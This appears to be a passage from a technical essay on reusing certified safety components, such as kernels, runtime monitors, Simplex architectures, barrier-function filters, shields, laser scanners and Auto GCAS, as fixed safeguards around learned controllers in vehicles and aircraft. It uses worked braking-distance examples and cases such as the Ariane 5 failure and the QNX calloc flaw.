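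The FAA accepts a component only after approving a product that contains it, and then sends the developer an acceptance letter. Later projects can use the unchanged component, within the limits in the letter, without another FAA review of its data, as long as the new use raises no concerns about safety, installation, operation, function or performance. The FAA must also emphasise in the letter that acceptance in one project "is not approval in any other project".

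The integrator still has substantial work to do. The FAA expects it to test the component together with the new hardware and the other software, and to check that there is enough memory and processor time. The developer must analyse the effects of any settings that users can change and list the tests those settings affect, so that the integrator can repeat the tests with its own values. A monitor with configurable speed limits and protected zones would have many such settings.

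The FAA also expects the developer to keep a list of the component's users after the sale and to share reports of problems with them. Each new user has to investigate the component's record in service. Evidence about a component can therefore grow as more integrators use it, and it can also become less favorable.

In all these arrangements, the evidence that carries over is about the component. A test showing that the monitor commands braking within 50 milliseconds still counts in a second vehicle with the same hardware and compiled code. The claim that the vehicle will stop before it hits someone does not carry over, because it depends on the brakes, the floor, the sensors and the people nearby. Premise 1 is therefore true of evidence whose assumptions still hold, but not of the conclusion that the first vehicle was safe.

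### Working code in the wrong rocket

The best-known failure of reused software, in which nobody checked the assumptions, destroyed the European launcher Ariane 5 on its first flight, on 4 June 1996. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, states that the launcher veered off its path about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, then broke up and exploded.

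The fault was in software that Ariane 5 inherited from Ariane 4. The software ran in the inertial reference systems, which measure a launcher's movement and orientation. According to the board's account, hosted by Clemson University, the error arose in a function that aligns the system's measuring platform before lift-off. The function had no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds because of an Ariane 4 requirement that did not apply to Ariane 5.

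One of the function's results depended on the launcher's horizontal velocity, and on Ariane 5 this result was unexpectedly high. The software tried to convert it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit whole number, which can be no greater than 32,767. The result was too large, and the conversion had no protection against this. BTW Media reports that the error made the unit's processor shut down, as its specification required. The launcher carried two identical units for redundancy, but they failed about one data cycle apart because both ran the same program on the same input.

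According to the European Space Agency's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board Report* (1996), the launcher completely lost its guidance and attitude information. Its engine nozzles swung to their extreme positions, and it turned so abruptly that the boosters' electrical links broke, which triggered its self-destruction.

In an analysis hosted by the University of Bielefeld, the computer scientist Gérard Le Lann argued that the Ariane 5 failure had a single root cause, a fault in system engineering, and that the overflow was only a later consequence. The failure can also be described as an ordinary programming error, since a check on one conversion would have prevented it, but the evidence about how the engineers prepared the flight supports Le Lann. BTW Media reports that the specification for the inertial units left out Ariane 5's trajectory data, and that the tests of the complete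 control system used simulated outputs in place of the real units. The engineers therefore lost two chances to see how the old code responded to the new flight path.

The accident shows what a certificate would have needed to contain. It is not evidence that a certificate failed, because nobody had certified this software to IEC 61508, whose first edition came out two years later. If a safety manual had given the highest horizontal value that the alignment function could handle, an engineer could have compared it with the planned trajectory. That would have required the original developers to record the limit. An integrator can check only the assumptions that someone has written down or that a test in the new conditions exposes.

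ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* addresses both problems. It calls for complete tests with realistic input and as much real equipment as possible, a separate software review for each item of equipment, and switching off any function not needed in flight. In its guidance, the FAA raises a similar concern about unused functions. It also expects a reusable component to tolerate values outside the normal range, because the component will meet conditions its developer did not foresee. The developer therefore shares responsibility with the integrator.

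The same mistake could easily occur in a vehicle's monitor. Suppose the monitor calculates the braking distance as v²/2a, where v is the speed and a is the braking rate, and stores the answer in millimetres as a signed 16-bit number, which can be no larger than 32,767. The first vehicle travels at 2 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so the answer is 2,000 millimetres. The integrator then installs the monitor in a heavy tractor that travels at 6 metres per second and brakes at half the rate. The tractor's braking distance is 36 metres, or 36,000 millimetres, which is too large to store. On many processors the stored value would wrap round to −29,536. The monitor would then compare the distance to an obstacle 10 metres ahead with a negative braking distance, and would not brake.

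Every test from the first vehicle would still be correct. A supplier could prevent the failure by using a larger number format, making the monitor brake whenever a value is out of range, or stating the limit in the safety manual and rejecting settings that exceed it.

A fault response that suits one application may also be wrong for another. Shutting down a processor may be acceptable if the machine can then stop safely, but a launcher in flight cannot. The board therefore recommended that sensors such as the inertial units never stop sending their best available data. Each time an integrator reuses a monitor, they need to check that its safe state suits the new application.

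### Frozen code keeps its faults

Read-only memory keeps code unchanged but doesn't make it correct. A program can check at start-up that its own code is unchanged by calculating a checksum and comparing it with a stored value. If the code already contained a fault when the supplier calculated the stored value, the checksum will still match.

Safety-certified versions of QNX, another real-time operating system, contained an old fault. On 17 August 2021 its maker, BlackBerry, disclosed a flaw in calloc(), a function that programs use to request memory while running. *BadAlloc Vulnerability Affecting BlackBerry QNX RTOS* (2021), an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists the affected products, which include versions of QNX OS for Safety, QNX OS for Automotive Safety and the Safe Kernel.

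The flaw was an integer overflow, the same general kind of error as in the braking example. A program gives calloc() a number of items and the size of each, and the function multiplies them to find how much memory to reserve. On a 32-bit computer, a request for 65,537 items of 65,536 bytes comes to about 4.3 billion bytes, slightly more than a 32-bit number can hold, so the product wraps round to 65,536. If calloc() doesn't check for this, it reserves room for only one item but reports success, and the program may then write far beyond the end of that memory.

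BlackBerry's advisory, reproduced in *Cybersecurity Alert* (2021), gives the flaw a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. The flaw was present in QNX OS for Safety 1.0.1 and earlier, which the advisory describes as compliant with IEC 61508, ISO 26262 or both. The advisory does not give the scope of each certificate, so the C library that contained the function may have had a different certification status from the kernel.

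Whether the flaw was dangerous depended on the product that contained it. To exploit it, an attacker had to control the size of a memory request and what the program then did with the memory. BlackBerry said the flaw did not affect systems with no external interfaces or applications that never passed user-defined sizes to calloc(). CISA knew of no attacks that had used the flaw. IEC 61508 has few requirements on deliberate attacks. Even in the third edition, they apply only to hazard and risk analysis, and the IEC refers readers to separate security standards for the rest.

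A frozen component does not benefit from its supplier's later improvements. BlackBerry said that the QNX versions affected by the flaw dated from 2012 and earlier, according to IT World Canada's *BlackBerry warns of vulnerability in QNX development platform*. In 2021, customers who had moved to a newer version were already safe, while those who had kept an old one, perhaps to preserve their evidence, still had the flaw.

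SAFERTOS would not have had this fault in its kernel, because it allocates no memory dynamically. The 61508 Association encourages the same approach in safety software generally, and asks assessors to look for designs that restrict dynamic allocation, for example to the start-up sequence. Avoiding dynamic allocation removes one class of error, but an integrator could reintroduce it by calling calloc() from the compiler's library in the application. The design also does not protect against other kernel errors, such as running tasks in the wrong order.

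### Repairing a defect in read-only code

Suppose the warehouse vehicle's monitor runs on a kernel in ROM, and the supplier reports that one of the kernel's message functions sometimes loses a message when its queue is full. If the lost message contains a distance reading, the monitor may act on an old one. The integrator can't edit the ROM but has several other options.

| Remedy | What changes | What the integrator must assess |
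|---|---|---|
| Keep the kernel as it is | Nothing | Whether the application can ever fill the queue, and what happens if it does |
| Avoid the faulty function | The application or monitor | The new code and its timing, and whether any call to the old function remains |
| Restrict the vehicle's use | Settings or operating rules | Whether the restriction prevents the harm and whether people will follow it |
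| Redirect the processor to a patch | Part of the code that runs | The patched kernel as a new version, and the loading of the patch at each start |
| Run a corrected kernel from flash memory | The whole kernel | Evidence for the new version, then tests with the application and hardware |
| Fit a chip with corrected ROM | The kernel and possibly other hardware | Evidence for the new version, compatibility of the chip, and tests in the vehicle |

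Keeping the kernel can be legitimate. The FAA requires integrators to analyse every open problem report for a reused component and make sure it does not affect safety in their own system. If the monitor reads each message as soon as it arrives and its queue has room for 20, the integrator may be able to show that the queue never fills. That argument depends on how often messages arrive, so the integrator would need to redo it after fitting a faster sensor.

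If the queue can fill, avoiding the function is usually the least disruptive fix. The monitor could instead read distances from a fixed place in memory that always holds the latest value. The kernel's machine code stays the same, so its existing tests still apply to the functions the monitor uses. But the monitor has changed, so if a supplier provided it with its own certificate, that certificate covers only the old version, and the supplier would have to assess the new version and reissue the monitor.

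Restrictions on use can help while engineers prepare a permanent repair. For the QNX flaw, BlackBerry recommended isolating devices from business networks and closing unnecessary connections, and it described all such measures as temporary. In the warehouse, the integrator might lower the vehicle's speed limit so that a slightly old distance reading still leaves room to stop. It would then have to recalculate the braking distance and test the vehicle at the new limit.

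Some processors allow small patches to code in ROM. The Cortex-M3 processor in the LM3S9B96 can redirect a few instruction addresses to replacement code in working memory. The ROM keeps its original contents, but the kernel that runs is no longer the one the supplier tested. The patch is lost when the power goes off, so the start-up program must load it correctly every time before the monitor starts.

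Using a corrected copy in flash memory avoids that problem but creates others. Texas Instruments used this method for the faulty hardware library in the same chip. With a kernel, the integrator would have to direct every function call and the kernel's interrupts to the new copy, and confirm that none still led to the old one. If the integrator compiled the copy, they would also have to control the compiler's settings, because the 61508 Association advises assessors to treat any change in optimisation level as a significant modification. On the LM3S9B96, moving the kernel to flash would also have exposed it to the flash corruption that led Texas Instruments to withdraw the chip.

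A new chip with corrected ROM would restore the original arrangement, but would require a visit to every vehicle. CISA warned QNX users that updating a device might mean taking it out of service or sending it away to have its memory physically replaced. Some manufacturers with their own variants of QNX would also have to develop and test the correction themselves.

For any change to the code, the integrator first does an impact analysis to identify which requirements, functions and tests the change could affect. The FAA gives examples of results that should cause concern: less than 5% of memory left spare, less than 10% of processing time left spare, or a need to repeat more than half of the analysis of how parts of the software depend on one another. A small correction can therefore require much less work than the original development. But the FAA's acceptance letter does not cover a changed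 component, which needs acceptance as part of another project. An integrator who changes the component without the developer's help also takes over responsibility for showing that it meets the software standard.

A reusable component can lose that status even if its code has not changed since the FAA accepted it. When the FAA finds an unsafe condition in aircraft, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to correct the condition. A directive on any system that contains the component may end the component's reusable status. The supplier and its other customers then have to work out whether the same problem affects their products.

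## How a fixed monitor limits a learned controller

The second premise of the argument for transfer is that one specification serves many applications. This is harder to achieve for a monitor than for a kernel, because a monitor has to judge when a machine is about to become dangerous, which depends on how that machine moves. Control engineers have methods for making this judgement for many kinds of machine without looking inside the controller. But these methods need facts about each machine, which limits how much of a monitor a supplier can fix in advance.

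### The Simplex architecture

The best-known method is Simplex, which Lui Sha, Danbing Seto and colleagues developed in the 1990s. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) described it in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. They wanted operators to be able to upgrade a running plant's control software without causing an accident if the new version was faulty. The untrusted software was ordinary code rather than a learned controller, but Simplex had the same aim of letting engineers change a controller without proving each new version safe.

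In a Simplex system, the untrusted controller normally runs the machine. A decision module watches the machine's state and can transfer control to a simpler, trusted controller. In the warehouse vehicle, the decision module is the monitor and the trusted controller is the fallback that brakes to a stop. Crenshaw (2008), summarising a 2001 paper by Sha, wrote that such a system keeps the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

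*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes the monitor and fallback as "pre-certified", the same word WITTENSTEIN uses for SAFERTOS. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex as the last layer of protection around learned controllers, because realistic learned systems still can't be completely verified. The Simplex structure is general, but in this proposal engineers take the monitor's thresholds from tests of the particular system and its safety constraints from verification.

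Simplex protects only against faults in the untrusted controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the monitor and fallback must run in every control cycle, so an operating system fault that crashes either of them removes the protection. Delays caused by other software can do the same.

### Recoverable states and the switching rule

A monitor has to act while the fallback can still prevent a collision. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines two sets of states. A state is admissible if it satisfies all the safety constraints and operating limits. It is recoverable if it is admissible and the fallback, starting there, would keep the machine in recoverable states from then on. A vehicle moving at 1.5 metres per second towards a rack 10 centimetres away is in an admissible state, because it hasn't hit anything, but not in a recoverable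 one.

For a vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle, the state is its distance d from the obstacle and its speed v. Once the brakes are working, the recoverable states are those in which d is at least the braking distance, v²/(2a), where a is the braking rate. As the vehicle brakes, d and v²/(2a) fall by the same amount, so if it starts in this set, it stays there until it stops.

The monitor applies the following test in each control cycle. Let x be the current state, u the command from the learned controller, and R the set of recoverable states. Let F(x, u) be every state the machine could reach by the next check if it follows the command, allowing for all the disturbances the designers consider possible. The monitor accepts the command only if

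F(x, u) ⊆ R

which means that every one of those states is recoverable. Otherwise, the fallback takes over immediately.

Suppose the warehouse vehicle's monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and its brakes take another 0.1 seconds to act and then slow it at 1.5 m/s². The vehicle is moving at 1.4 m/s when the learned controller commands an acceleration of 1 m/s². By the next check, the vehicle would have travelled 0.145 m and reached 1.5 m/s. It would then need 0.90 m to stop, including 0.15 m travelled before the brakes act. If the obstacle is now 1.10 m away, 0.955 m would remain at the next check, so the monitor accepts the command. If the obstacle is 1.00 m away, only 0.855 m would remain, so the monitor brakes at once. From its present speed the vehicle needs about 0.79 m to stop, which leaves it about 0.2 m from the obstacle.

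If the machine is in a recoverable state at one check, it will be in one at the next, because either the monitor has accepted a command that leads to one or the fallback is in control. Repeating this reasoning for each later check gives the guarantee. The proof doesn't depend on how the learned controller chose its command, so it still holds after engineers retrain the controller, provided the machine still moves as F predicts.

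Many monitors use a simpler test. The designers shrink the recoverable set by a margin, based on how fast the state can change and the length of a control cycle, and the monitor brakes when the state leaves the smaller set. For the vehicle, this gives a stopping zone. If T is the total response time, the stopping distance is

v·T + v²/(2a)

At a speed of v = 1.5 m/s, with a reaction time of T = 0.2 s and a braking deceleration of a = 1.5 m/s², the stopping distance vT + v²/(2a) is 0.30 + 0.75 = 1.05 m. The monitor can then brake whenever it detects an obstacle within 1.05 m, which takes a single comparison.

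This calculation assumes the vehicle does not speed up during the response time. If the learned controller could accelerate the vehicle at 1 m/s² for those 0.2 seconds, it would reach 1.7 m/s and need 1.28 m to stop. A fixed zone of 1.05 m is therefore long enough only if something independent of the learned controller limits the speed to 1.5 m/s.

For machines with more complicated motion, finding the recoverable set takes much of the effort. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes how early Simplex designers used an elliptical region around the fallback's operating point. Such a region is easy to check but leaves out many states from which the fallback could recover. Later researchers used reachability analysis, which calculates which states the machine could reach, to give the untrusted controller a larger region to operate in. One variant uses an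 adaptive fallback that estimates and compensates for errors in the model of the machine, as long as those errors stay within a known bound.

The monitor also needs a rule for returning control. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the switch returns control to the high-performance controller when the system is safe and stable. If the warehouse monitor released the brakes as soon as the distance exceeded 1.05 m, the learned controller could drive forward again and approach the obstacle in a series of jerks. The integrator might instead require a clear distance of 1.5 m for two seconds, but would then have two more settings to justify.

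### Checking the fallback while the machine runs

Classical Simplex requires a proof, for each machine, that the fallback is safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a survey of these methods, describes one approach that puts most of the verification work into the monitor and fallback, and another that assumes nothing about the fallback's safety.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) followed the second approach in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. Their monitor always keeps a reserve plan that it has already checked. When the untrusted controller proposes a command, the fallback supplies a sequence of commands to follow it, and the monitor predicts where the command and the sequence would lead. If the result is safe, the machine carries out the proposed command and the new sequence becomes the reserve plan. Otherwise, the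 machine follows the old plan.

Even the fallback can then be a neural network. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks steered groups of simulated F-16s and occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

This approach is attractive for a supplier who wants to sell one monitor to many integrators, because each integrator could use a different fallback without a new proof. But the monitor still needs a model of the machine to predict where each plan leads. If the model has the wrong braking rate, the monitor can approve plans that end in a collision.

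### Filters that adjust a command

Simplex replaces the learned controller's command with the fallback's, whereas a control barrier function filter changes the learned controller's command only as much as needed to keep the machine safe. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) sets out the filter method, with cars as the intended application.

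The designer first chooses a function h of the machine's state that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The machine's motion is written as ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes how the state changes without a command and g describes the effect of the command u. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

∇h(x)·[f(x) + g(x)u] ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes under the command, and α on the right is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. The safety margin h can therefore fall quickly while it is large, but only more slowly as it shrinks, and not at all once it reaches zero. Ames and colleagues proved that a machine meeting this condition stays in the safe set if it starts there. In each control cycle, the filter solves a small optimisation problem (a quadratic program) to find the permitted command closest to the controller's.

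For the warehouse vehicle, the designer could choose h = d − v²/(2a) and α(h) = 2h, ignoring the response time for simplicity. If u is the vehicle's acceleration, the inequality becomes

u ≤ a(2h/v − 1)

At 1.5 m/s with an obstacle 1.5 m away, h is 0.75 m and the acceleration limit is zero, so the vehicle may hold its speed but not increase it. If it were still moving at that speed 1.125 m from the obstacle, the filter would require braking at 0.75 m/s², half the full rate, and at 0.75 m it would require full braking. The filter therefore slows the vehicle gradually, whereas a Simplex monitor would have stopped it abruptly.

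The number 2 in α(h) is a setting, and a larger value makes the filter act later and more sharply. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for industrial systems that engineers can tune with one such parameter. The filter guarantees that the system stays within its limits if disturbances stay within a known bound. For computers too slow to run the exact filter in time, the paper offers a learned approximation, but the formal guarantee applies only to the exact filter. A supplier who wanted to certify a non-learned monitor would have to use the exact filter and show that it always finishes in time.

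The filter also assumes that a permitted command exists. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that the optimisation problem can have no solution when the safety limit conflicts with what the machine's motors or brakes can do. In the example above, the filter requires braking at 1.5 m/s² when the obstacle is 0.75 m away. If a heavy load limits braking to 1.0 m/s², no command satisfies the inequality. For certain linear systems, the paper provides tests that show in advance where a permitted command will always exist. An engineer would have to repeat the test whenever the machine's limits changed.

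### Shields built from a finite model

Shielding uses a simplified model with a finite number of states. The designer divides the machine's surroundings into cells and its speed into steps, then lists where each action could lead from each state. The designer also specifies what must never happen, using temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events.

An algorithm then works backwards. It marks every collision state as unsafe, then repeatedly marks any state in which all the available actions might lead to an unsafe state, until it finds no more. Each remaining state has at least one action that is certain to avoid the unsafe states, whatever the surroundings do within the model. The algorithm lists these actions for each state in a table, and the shield blocks all others.

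*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) says that a shield depends on the model, the rule and the controller's observed behaviour, but not on how the learning algorithm works. In every scenario the paper tested, learning agents with a shield performed at least as well as those without one, and usually learned better.

Larger cells make the shield more cautious. Suppose the warehouse model uses cells 0.5 m long. A vehicle at 1.5 m/s needs 1.05 m to stop. If an obstacle is in the cell between 1.0 and 1.5 m ahead, the shield has to treat it as 1.0 m away, which is too close. The vehicle must therefore start braking before the obstacle enters that cell, even though it could often have waited. Smaller cells let the vehicle brake later but make the table larger.

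The original method depends on the model including everything that can happen. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets designers give a range of probabilities for each outcome instead of an exact value, and proves that the shield remains sound across the whole range. The proof still requires the finite model to be a valid abstraction of the real system. If a heavy vehicle slides one cell further than the model allows, the shield may permit an action that leads to a collision.

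### Unchanged code with a heavier load

All these methods allow the learned controller to do anything, but they require the machine to behave as the model predicts. The stopping-distance rule shows what happens when the machine does not.

The integrator sets the warehouse vehicle's stopping zone to 1.05 m, based on braking at 1.5 m/s². The warehouse then starts using the vehicle for heavier pallets, and it can now brake at only 1.0 m/s². The stopping distance becomes 0.30 + 1.125 m, or about 1.43 m. If the zone is still 1.05 m, the vehicle travels 0.30 m before its brakes act and has 0.75 m left. Its speed when it reaches the obstacle is

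√(1.5² − 2 × 1.0 × 0.75) ≈ 0.87 m/s

The vehicle has lost two thirds of its kinetic energy by then, but it still hits the obstacle at more than half its original speed.

The monitor worked correctly. Its code is the same, it detected the obstacle at the specified distance, and it commanded braking on time. The overflow in the earlier tractor example was a software fault that a careful supplier could have removed, but this error is in a number that describes the vehicle, so the supplier has nothing to correct.

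A downward slope of 3% has a similar effect. Gravity reduces the original braking rate from 1.5 to about 1.2 m/s², which increases the stopping distance to 1.23 m. A person walking towards the vehicle at 1 m/s makes a larger difference. They cover 1.2 m in the 1.2 seconds the vehicle takes to stop, so the zone has to be at least 2.25 m long.

The integrator could set the zone for the worst combination of load, slope and walking speed, but the vehicle would then stop more often than it needs to. The vehicle could instead weigh its load and adjust the zone, which would be more efficient but would make the weighing sensor part of the safety function.

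### Engine, configuration data and machine model

These examples suggest dividing a monitor into three parts. The engine is the code that applies the rule. It uses configuration data, which contains the limits people have chosen for an application, and a machine model, which describes how the machine and its sensors behave.

| Part | Contents in the warehouse vehicle | What changes it | Evidence for it |
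|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | Code that reads distance and speed, calculates the stopping distance and commands braking | A new version from the supplier | The supplier's reviews and tests, for the same processor and compiler |
| Configuration data | Speed limit, shape of the protected zone, assumed walking speed, conditions for restarting | A new site, route or operating rule | The integrator's reasons for each value, and tests using those values |
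| Machine model | Braking rate at full load, response time, sensor error, vehicle dimensions | New brakes, tyres, loads, floors or sensors | Measurements of the actual machine |

Engineers have to justify configuration data and the machine model differently, even though both may be stored in the same file. They choose a speed limit of 1.5 m/s, but a braking rate of 1.5 m/s² is a claim about the vehicle that a test on a wet floor could show to be false.

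A supplier could freeze the engine much as it would a kernel. The specification might require a braking command within 50 milliseconds whenever the distance falls below v·T + v²/(2a), for all values of T and a within a stated range. The supplier could verify that the engine meets this requirement once for the whole range, and the specification would then cover every vehicle whose values are within that range. Premise 2 is true of this part of the monitor.

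The integrator still has to justify the machine model and configuration data for its own vehicle. The engine can reject a value outside the permitted range, but a value within the range can still be wrong, as happened with the heavier pallets.

One engine can also serve only a limited range of machines. The stopping-distance rule suits wheeled vehicles that are safe when stationary, but not a drone or a two-legged robot, which may fall if it stops. An engine that accepts any mathematical model of a machine, as in the work of Mehmood and colleagues, could cover all of these. However, the integrator would have to supply and validate a much more detailed model, so more of the safety argument would be outside the engine's certificate.

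### Certified scanners in mobile robots

Many makers of warehouse robots already use a fixed monitor with this structure. A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam horizontally a little above the floor and calculates distances from the time the light takes to return. The integrator uses the supplier's software to draw a protective field around the vehicle. If anything enters the field, the scanner switches off its safety outputs, and a small certified computer called the safety controller stops the vehicle. The safety controller can also measure the vehicle's speed and select a longer field at higher speeds.

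The same model of scanner can stop the vehicle whether the navigation software uses fixed routes, conventional planning or a learned policy. The navigation software is not involved in the stop, so manufacturers can update it without changing the code that stops the vehicle.

The scanner is certified to detect an object of a specified size within the field and switch its outputs within a specified time, but the certificate does not cover whether the field is long enough for the vehicle to brake in time. In the terms used above, the scanner contains the engine, the field is configuration data, and the integrator obtains the machine model by measuring how the loaded vehicle stops.

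Suppliers are now extending this approach to other sensors. *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor* (Begg, 2026) describes a newly certified device that uses sound to detect objects in three dimensions. Its maker designed it for autonomous mobile robots and industrial automation (*Sonair Launches Safety-Certified Sensor for Robots and Industrial Automation*, Automation World, 2026). A three-dimensional sensor could detect some objects above or below a laser scanner's plane, such as an overhanging load, but the integrator would still need to decide at what distance from an object the vehicle should start braking.

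The company that uses the robots also shares responsibility for the application with the integrator. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) describes a US standard, ANSI/A3 R15.08-3-2026, on the duties of these companies. A warehouse's managers could lengthen the braking distance without modifying the robot, by accepting heavier pallets or leaving a floor wet.

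The widespread use of scanners is good evidence that a fixed stopping function can stay in place while the navigation software changes. It does not show how often robots with learned navigation still hit people, which also depends on hazards the scanner cannot detect.

### The F-16's ground collision avoidance system

A more demanding example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control of a fighter aircraft when it is about to hit the ground. Lockheed Martin, NASA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed it. The untrusted controller is a human pilot, who may be unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on a target. AFRL describes Auto GCAS as the most notable use of run-time assurance, the general name for methods such as Simplex. AFRL researchers are working on similar protection for AI controllers.

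Air Force Magazine described the F-16 version in about 2015. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, the system uses satellite and inertial navigation to locate the aircraft on the map and builds a profile of the highest points ahead. It also continually calculates the path the aircraft would take in an automatic recovery. If that path would hit the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. This is the Simplex switching rule, in which the monitor acts just before the fallback could no longer save the aircraft.

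The timing was especially important. Six earlier systems had only warned the pilot, and the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. A warning could not help an unconscious pilot, and many warnings came so early that pilots ignored them or switched the systems off. The developers asked test pilots to fly towards the ground at many angles and found that the pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. They designed the system to act when between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained. By then a pilot would normally have pulled up, but a computer could still recover the aircraft.

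*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks avoiding unnecessary interventions above recovering the aircraft. Unnecessary interventions can lead operators to switch a monitor off, and it then prevents no accidents. Even where a learned controller replaces the human operator, a warehouse manager might respond to unnecessary stops by asking for a smaller stopping zone.

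Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an older count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 fatalities from ground collisions. On 2 December 2026, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* reported that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division also gave totals of at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft.

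These recoveries are strong evidence that a fixed monitor can prevent accidents when the controller fails completely. Calculating how reliable the monitor is also requires the number of times it should have acted but did not.

Evidence on unnecessary interventions is weaker. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website, quotes a member of a US Air Force test squadron who recalled three unnecessary interventions in 1,000 hours of the squadron's flying. He mentioned another automatic recovery during a strafing run, which the squadron attributed to rising terrain. If he remembered correctly, unnecessary interventions were rare, but one person's account doesn't establish a rate for the fleet.

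### One system on many aircraft

Auto GCAS has spread beyond the original F-16s. It moved to the F-35 in 2019, and Aviation Week, a trade magazine, reports that the US Navy will begin installing it on two more types of aircraft. The US Air Force also plans to add it to its new trainer, the T-7A, according to Everstine's *U.S. Air Force Adding Auto GCAS To T-7As*.

Engineers have repeatedly had to adapt the automatic ground collision avoidance system. Even on the F-16, they adjusted its trajectory predictions, recovery manoeuvres and altitude buffers after 2010 to improve protection and reduce unnecessary interventions, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the Air Force tested the system. Older F-16s had analogue flight control computers, so they needed new processor cards to run the software. For the F-22, engineers kept the automatic recovery but replaced the terrain scanning with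 a preset altitude. AFRL's researchers also considered a sideways escape for heavily loaded transport aircraft, which might not be able to climb over a mountain.

The developers reused the idea and some of the algorithms, but they changed the monitor's machine model and configuration data and, on the F-22, the rule that the engine applied.

NASA came closer to a reusable engine with its Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), which includes a ground collision module. In a report for the FAA, *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) explain that NASA designed EVAA to be independent of any particular aircraft or mission. A separate "coupler" handles the details of each aircraft. The team connected EVAA to a commercially available autopilot and automatic throttle in a small aeroplane and flew it 53 times, for 61.3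 hours in total.

The autopilot served as the fallback and applied its own limits to every command, so a fault in the collision module could not move the controls to their extremes. But certified autopilots generally pull up at less than 2 g, compared with 5 g in the F-16. At the same speed, a 2 g pull-up from level flight has about four times the radius of a 5 g one. A small aeroplane flies much more slowly, which reduces the difference, but its monitor still can't use the F-16's timing. LeClair and colleagues found that giving the system several escape routes reduced the need for a hard pull-up.

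In these flights, the system avoided terrain in re-creations of real accidents and rarely intervened unnecessarily. The team also found critical deficiencies in the EVAA software.

Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested another version of EVAA on a much larger scale in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, also for the FAA. They built an autopilot for a simulated Cessna 172, a common four-seat aeroplane, then tuned EVAA's trajectory predictions to match how it flew. The system's overall protection rate was 98.45% in more than 60,000 simulated conditions. Many failures occurred near the aircraft's minimum flying speed and in very mountainous terrain.

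EVAA uses a model of the aeroplane to predict possible paths and checks for terrain only along them, so a prediction error can make it overlook a mountain. Hook and colleagues found that the predictions were very good in most conditions but drifted from the simulated aeroplane's path in left turns. The protection rate was 96.61% for climbing left turns and 98.78% for climbing right turns. The difference is consistent with the error in the model, although the simulations did not isolate it as the cause.

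The team measured unnecessary interventions by running EVAA on recorded data from more than 8,000 Cessna 172 flights near Van Nuys airport in California, totalling over 3,000 hours. The system would have intervened unnecessarily at least once in 34.05% of the flights, or roughly nine affected flights per ten flight hours. The F-16 pilot, by comparison, recalled three interventions in 1,000 hours.

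Some of this difference comes from the test itself. The recordings did not include details such as the aircraft's bank angle, so the researchers had to estimate them. Errors in the recorded altitude also caused some false interventions. Most unnecessary interventions happened around airports, often while pilots were practising landings. EVAA suppresses interventions in zones around runways, but these zones did not always work as intended.

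An integrator could enlarge the zones, but the aeroplane would then have less protection near the ground. The right size depends on the airport, the aircraft and the kind of flying, so NASA could not have set it in the engine. The roadmap by LeClair and colleagues likewise proposes evaluating each applicant's system against a detailed design standard that the applicant prepares, rather than issuing a single certificate for all small aeroplanes.

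## Keeping uncertified software from disturbing the monitor

The third premise of the argument for transfer is that uncertified software cannot disturb the certified part. The software around the warehouse vehicle's monitor will change often, as the integrator retrains the learned controller, replaces a network driver or adds a logging task. The more hardware the monitor shares with this software, the harder the premise is to establish.

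### Independence under IEC 61508

If one program on a computer performs a safety function, IEC 61508 by default treats all the software on that computer as safety-related. The 61508 Association tells assessors to accept an exception only when the design keeps failures in the other software from affecting the safety function. If the programs have different SILs and the designers can't show that they are independent, they must all be developed to the highest SIL among them. In a vehicle with a SIL 3 stopping function, that would include the learned controller, whose developers have no practical way to meet SIL 3. An integrator who can't establish premise 3 therefore can't run the stopping function and the learned controller on the same computer.

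The low-integrity and high-integrity parts don't have to be completely independent. According to *A safety concept for a wind power mixed criticality embedded system*, the probability of a failure that links them must be sufficiently low compared with the highest SIL involved.

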